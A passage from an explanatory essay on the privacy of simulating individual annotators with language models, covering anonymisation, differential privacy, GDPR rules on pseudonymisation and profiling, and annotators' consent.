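| Value profile | Less easily, unless it contains rare details | Guesses about the person's values | The person can read and edit it |
| Interview | Yes, often | Life events, opinions and details about other people | Redaction leaves many clues |

Dana can read and correct a value profile, but anyone else who obtains it can read it too. An employer might take the line "Tolerates sweeping statements about groups" as evidence of prejudice, whereas a leaked vector would mean nothing without the model that uses it. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles are guesses and that people may not want their underlying values exposed.

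### Collecting less information

Fleisig and colleagues propose reducing the risk by asking fewer sensitive questions and by predicting ratings without an ID that links each person to their labels. Removing the ID achieves little if the remaining answers are detailed. In their data, most full sets of answers belonged to only one person, so the answers alone link that person's labels.

The version with three questions, about race, social-media use and whether toxic comments are a problem, protects people better. It was as accurate as the version with full demographics, though less accurate than the one with every answer. On average, 31 people shared each combination of answers, but the standard deviation was 142, so a few combinations were very common and many had far fewer than 31 people. The k-anonymity standard requires at least k people in every combination, so an average of 31 doesn't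 guarantee even k = 2.

Collecting or publishing less data also hinders research. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of polarisation among annotators, was limited by a shortage of suitable datasets, because researchers often publish only one combined label per item or leave out the annotators' demographics.

Interviews contain more that can be cut. Park and colleagues' simulations lost little accuracy when the researchers deleted most of each transcript at random. Nobody knows how much a random cut would improve privacy, but a targeted one might do better. In Wen and Li's synthetic interviews, the first of eight answers contained nearly half of the personal details. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a targeted method in which a language model identifies the main topic of an interview, looks for phrases that someone could search for online, and makes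 unnecessary details more general. For an annotator simulation, the model would have to judge which details are unnecessary for predicting the person's labels.

### Groups and self-written profiles

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that replacing individual profiles with shared ones could ease privacy concerns. If the 17,280 people in Kumar and colleagues' data were divided among eight profiles, each would cover 2,160 people on average, so knowing someone's profile would reveal little about who they are. Shared profiles also kept much of the predictive value of individual ones in DICES-990 and OpinionQA, though less in the toxicity ratings.

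Assigning an annotator to a group can still expose their traits. Putting someone in the conservative group in OpinionQA, for example, would in effect record their politics. The software also needs the person's labels to choose a group. Deleting those labels afterwards would reduce the risk, but then nobody could check whether the assignment was right.

People who write their own profiles can decide what to disclose, but those profiles may make predictions less accurate, since self-written paragraphs did no better than demographics in Park and colleagues' study. Those paragraphs were general accounts of people's backgrounds, though. A short statement about the task, such as "I mind insults to groups more than swearing", might be more useful and less revealing.

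### Differential privacy for a whole person

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. To protect Dana as a person, the guarantee has to cover all her labels together. Take two training datasets that are identical except that one includes all of Dana's data and the other includes none. For any set S of possible trained models, the training method must satisfy

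P(result in S, with Dana) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without Dana) + δ

and the same inequality with the two datasets swapped. A small ε means that her data hardly changes the result, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

A guarantee for each separate label is much weaker. If ε is 0.5 per label and δ is zero, the guarantee for someone with 20 labels weakens to ε = 10. Her data could then make some results about 22,000 times as likely, so she has almost no guaranteed protection.

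A common way to protect all of a person's labels together is to calculate the change that each person's labels would make to the model, shrink any change above a fixed size, average the changes and add random noise. The noise has to be large enough to hide any one person's contribution. It harms the model less with 17,280 annotators than with 104, because each person makes up a smaller share of the average.

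The guarantee conflicts directly with learning an individual's habits, because a model that barely changes when Dana's data is removed cannot have memorised that she dislikes swearing. Suppose a model trained without Dana has a 20% chance of predicting a 4 when given her ID and comment 1, the joke full of swear words. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, training on her labels can raise that chance to 22% at most. With ε = 1 the limit is 54%, but the privacy guarantee is weaker.

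A model trained with differential privacy can still learn patterns that many people share, including how someone's rating of one comment helps predict their rating of another. If an annotator then supplies her past labels in a prompt, the model can use them to predict her other judgments. A method such as Sorensen and Choi's Opt-ICL is therefore easier to reconcile with differential privacy than one that stores a vector or output layer for each annotator.

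The training guarantee doesn't protect the labels in the prompt. Whoever runs the model can read them, and the predictions may reveal them to others. Dana could avoid this by storing her label history and running the model on her own device. Differential privacy also doesn't stop trait inference, because a model can learn from other people that certain labels go with certain politics and apply that pattern to Dana. Fleisig and colleagues suggest investigating differential privacy but did not test it.

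### European data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Under Article 3, it covers organisations established in the EU even if the people whose data they use live elsewhere, so a German university that models American annotators must follow it.

Article 4(5) of the GDPR defines pseudonymisation as processing data so that nobody can link it to a person without additional information that the organisation keeps separately. An annotator ID fits this definition if the platform keeps the list of names. Under Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. An attack that costs less than a dollar and takes four minutes makes it harder to argue that an interview transcript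 is anonymous.

The EU Court of Justice clarified the status of coded data in *EDPS v SRB* (Case C-413/23 P), decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, without having told the people concerned that Deloitte might receive them. The case fell under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. Three parts of the ruling matter for annotation:

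- A personal opinion is closely linked to the person who holds it, so it is information relating to that person. The same reasoning probably applies to a rating of how offensive a comment is.
- Coded data isn't automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. The answer depends on whether the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people.
- The organisation that collects the data must judge its duty to inform people from its own position at the time of collection. It can't omit a recipient merely because that recipient would be unable to identify anyone.

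A crowdsourcing platform that knows annotators' names holds personal data, but a researcher who receives only codes and labels may not. Publishing the dataset makes it harder to judge whether the data is personal, because the recipients could include an annotator's colleague or anyone with an AI agent that can search the web.

Predicting an identifiable annotator's ratings also appears to be profiling, which Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including by predicting their preferences or behaviour. The GDPR doesn't prohibit profiling in general, but it requires a legal basis for it, and Article 21 gives people a right to object in some circumstances. Article 22 sets stricter rules for solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Ending Dana's contract because of her value profile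 might have such an effect on her, but removing somebody else's comment because the model predicted she would dislike it normally would not.

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveals race, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, among other traits. Annotation datasets record several of these traits. The protection can also cover traits that are only inferred. In 2022, the EU Court of Justice held in Case C-184/20 that publishing the name of an official's partner could count as revealing the official's sexual orientation. A value profile that says or implies that an annotator is conservative could therefore need the same protection as a form on which the annotator had stated it.

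### What annotators have agreed to

Under the GDPR, consent has to be specific and informed, and people can withdraw it at any time. The law also allows other legal bases for using personal data, and it makes reusing data for scientific research easier if there are safeguards. A company that wants to replace paid annotators with simulations would find it harder to rely on those research provisions.

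People who agree to have their transcripts published have not necessarily agreed to be simulated. The Anthropic interviews show that people's expectations can differ from what a consent form says, even about publication. The interviewer told participants from the general workforce that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". After Li reported the successful matches, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li had asked the company to take down or hide the dataset, explain the risk to participants and ask for their consent again. By 8 January 2026, it had only clarified the dataset's description.

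Research on annotator models rarely addresses whether annotators have agreed to let a model imitate them. Orlikowski et al., Fleisig et al. and Sorensen et al. all reuse existing datasets, and none of their ethics statements discusses such consent. A consent form that covered simulation would have to explain that a model may predict people's judgments on new items, who may use the predictions and for what, whether the predictions could replace paid work, and how to withdraw. Withdrawing is simple if the model receives Dana's labels only in a prompt, but it may require retraining if her habits are stored in the weights.

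For older datasets, researchers could ask the platform to contact the annotators again, but only if the platform has kept the list that links codes to names. Deleting that list protects annotators from being identified but also makes it impossible to contact them.
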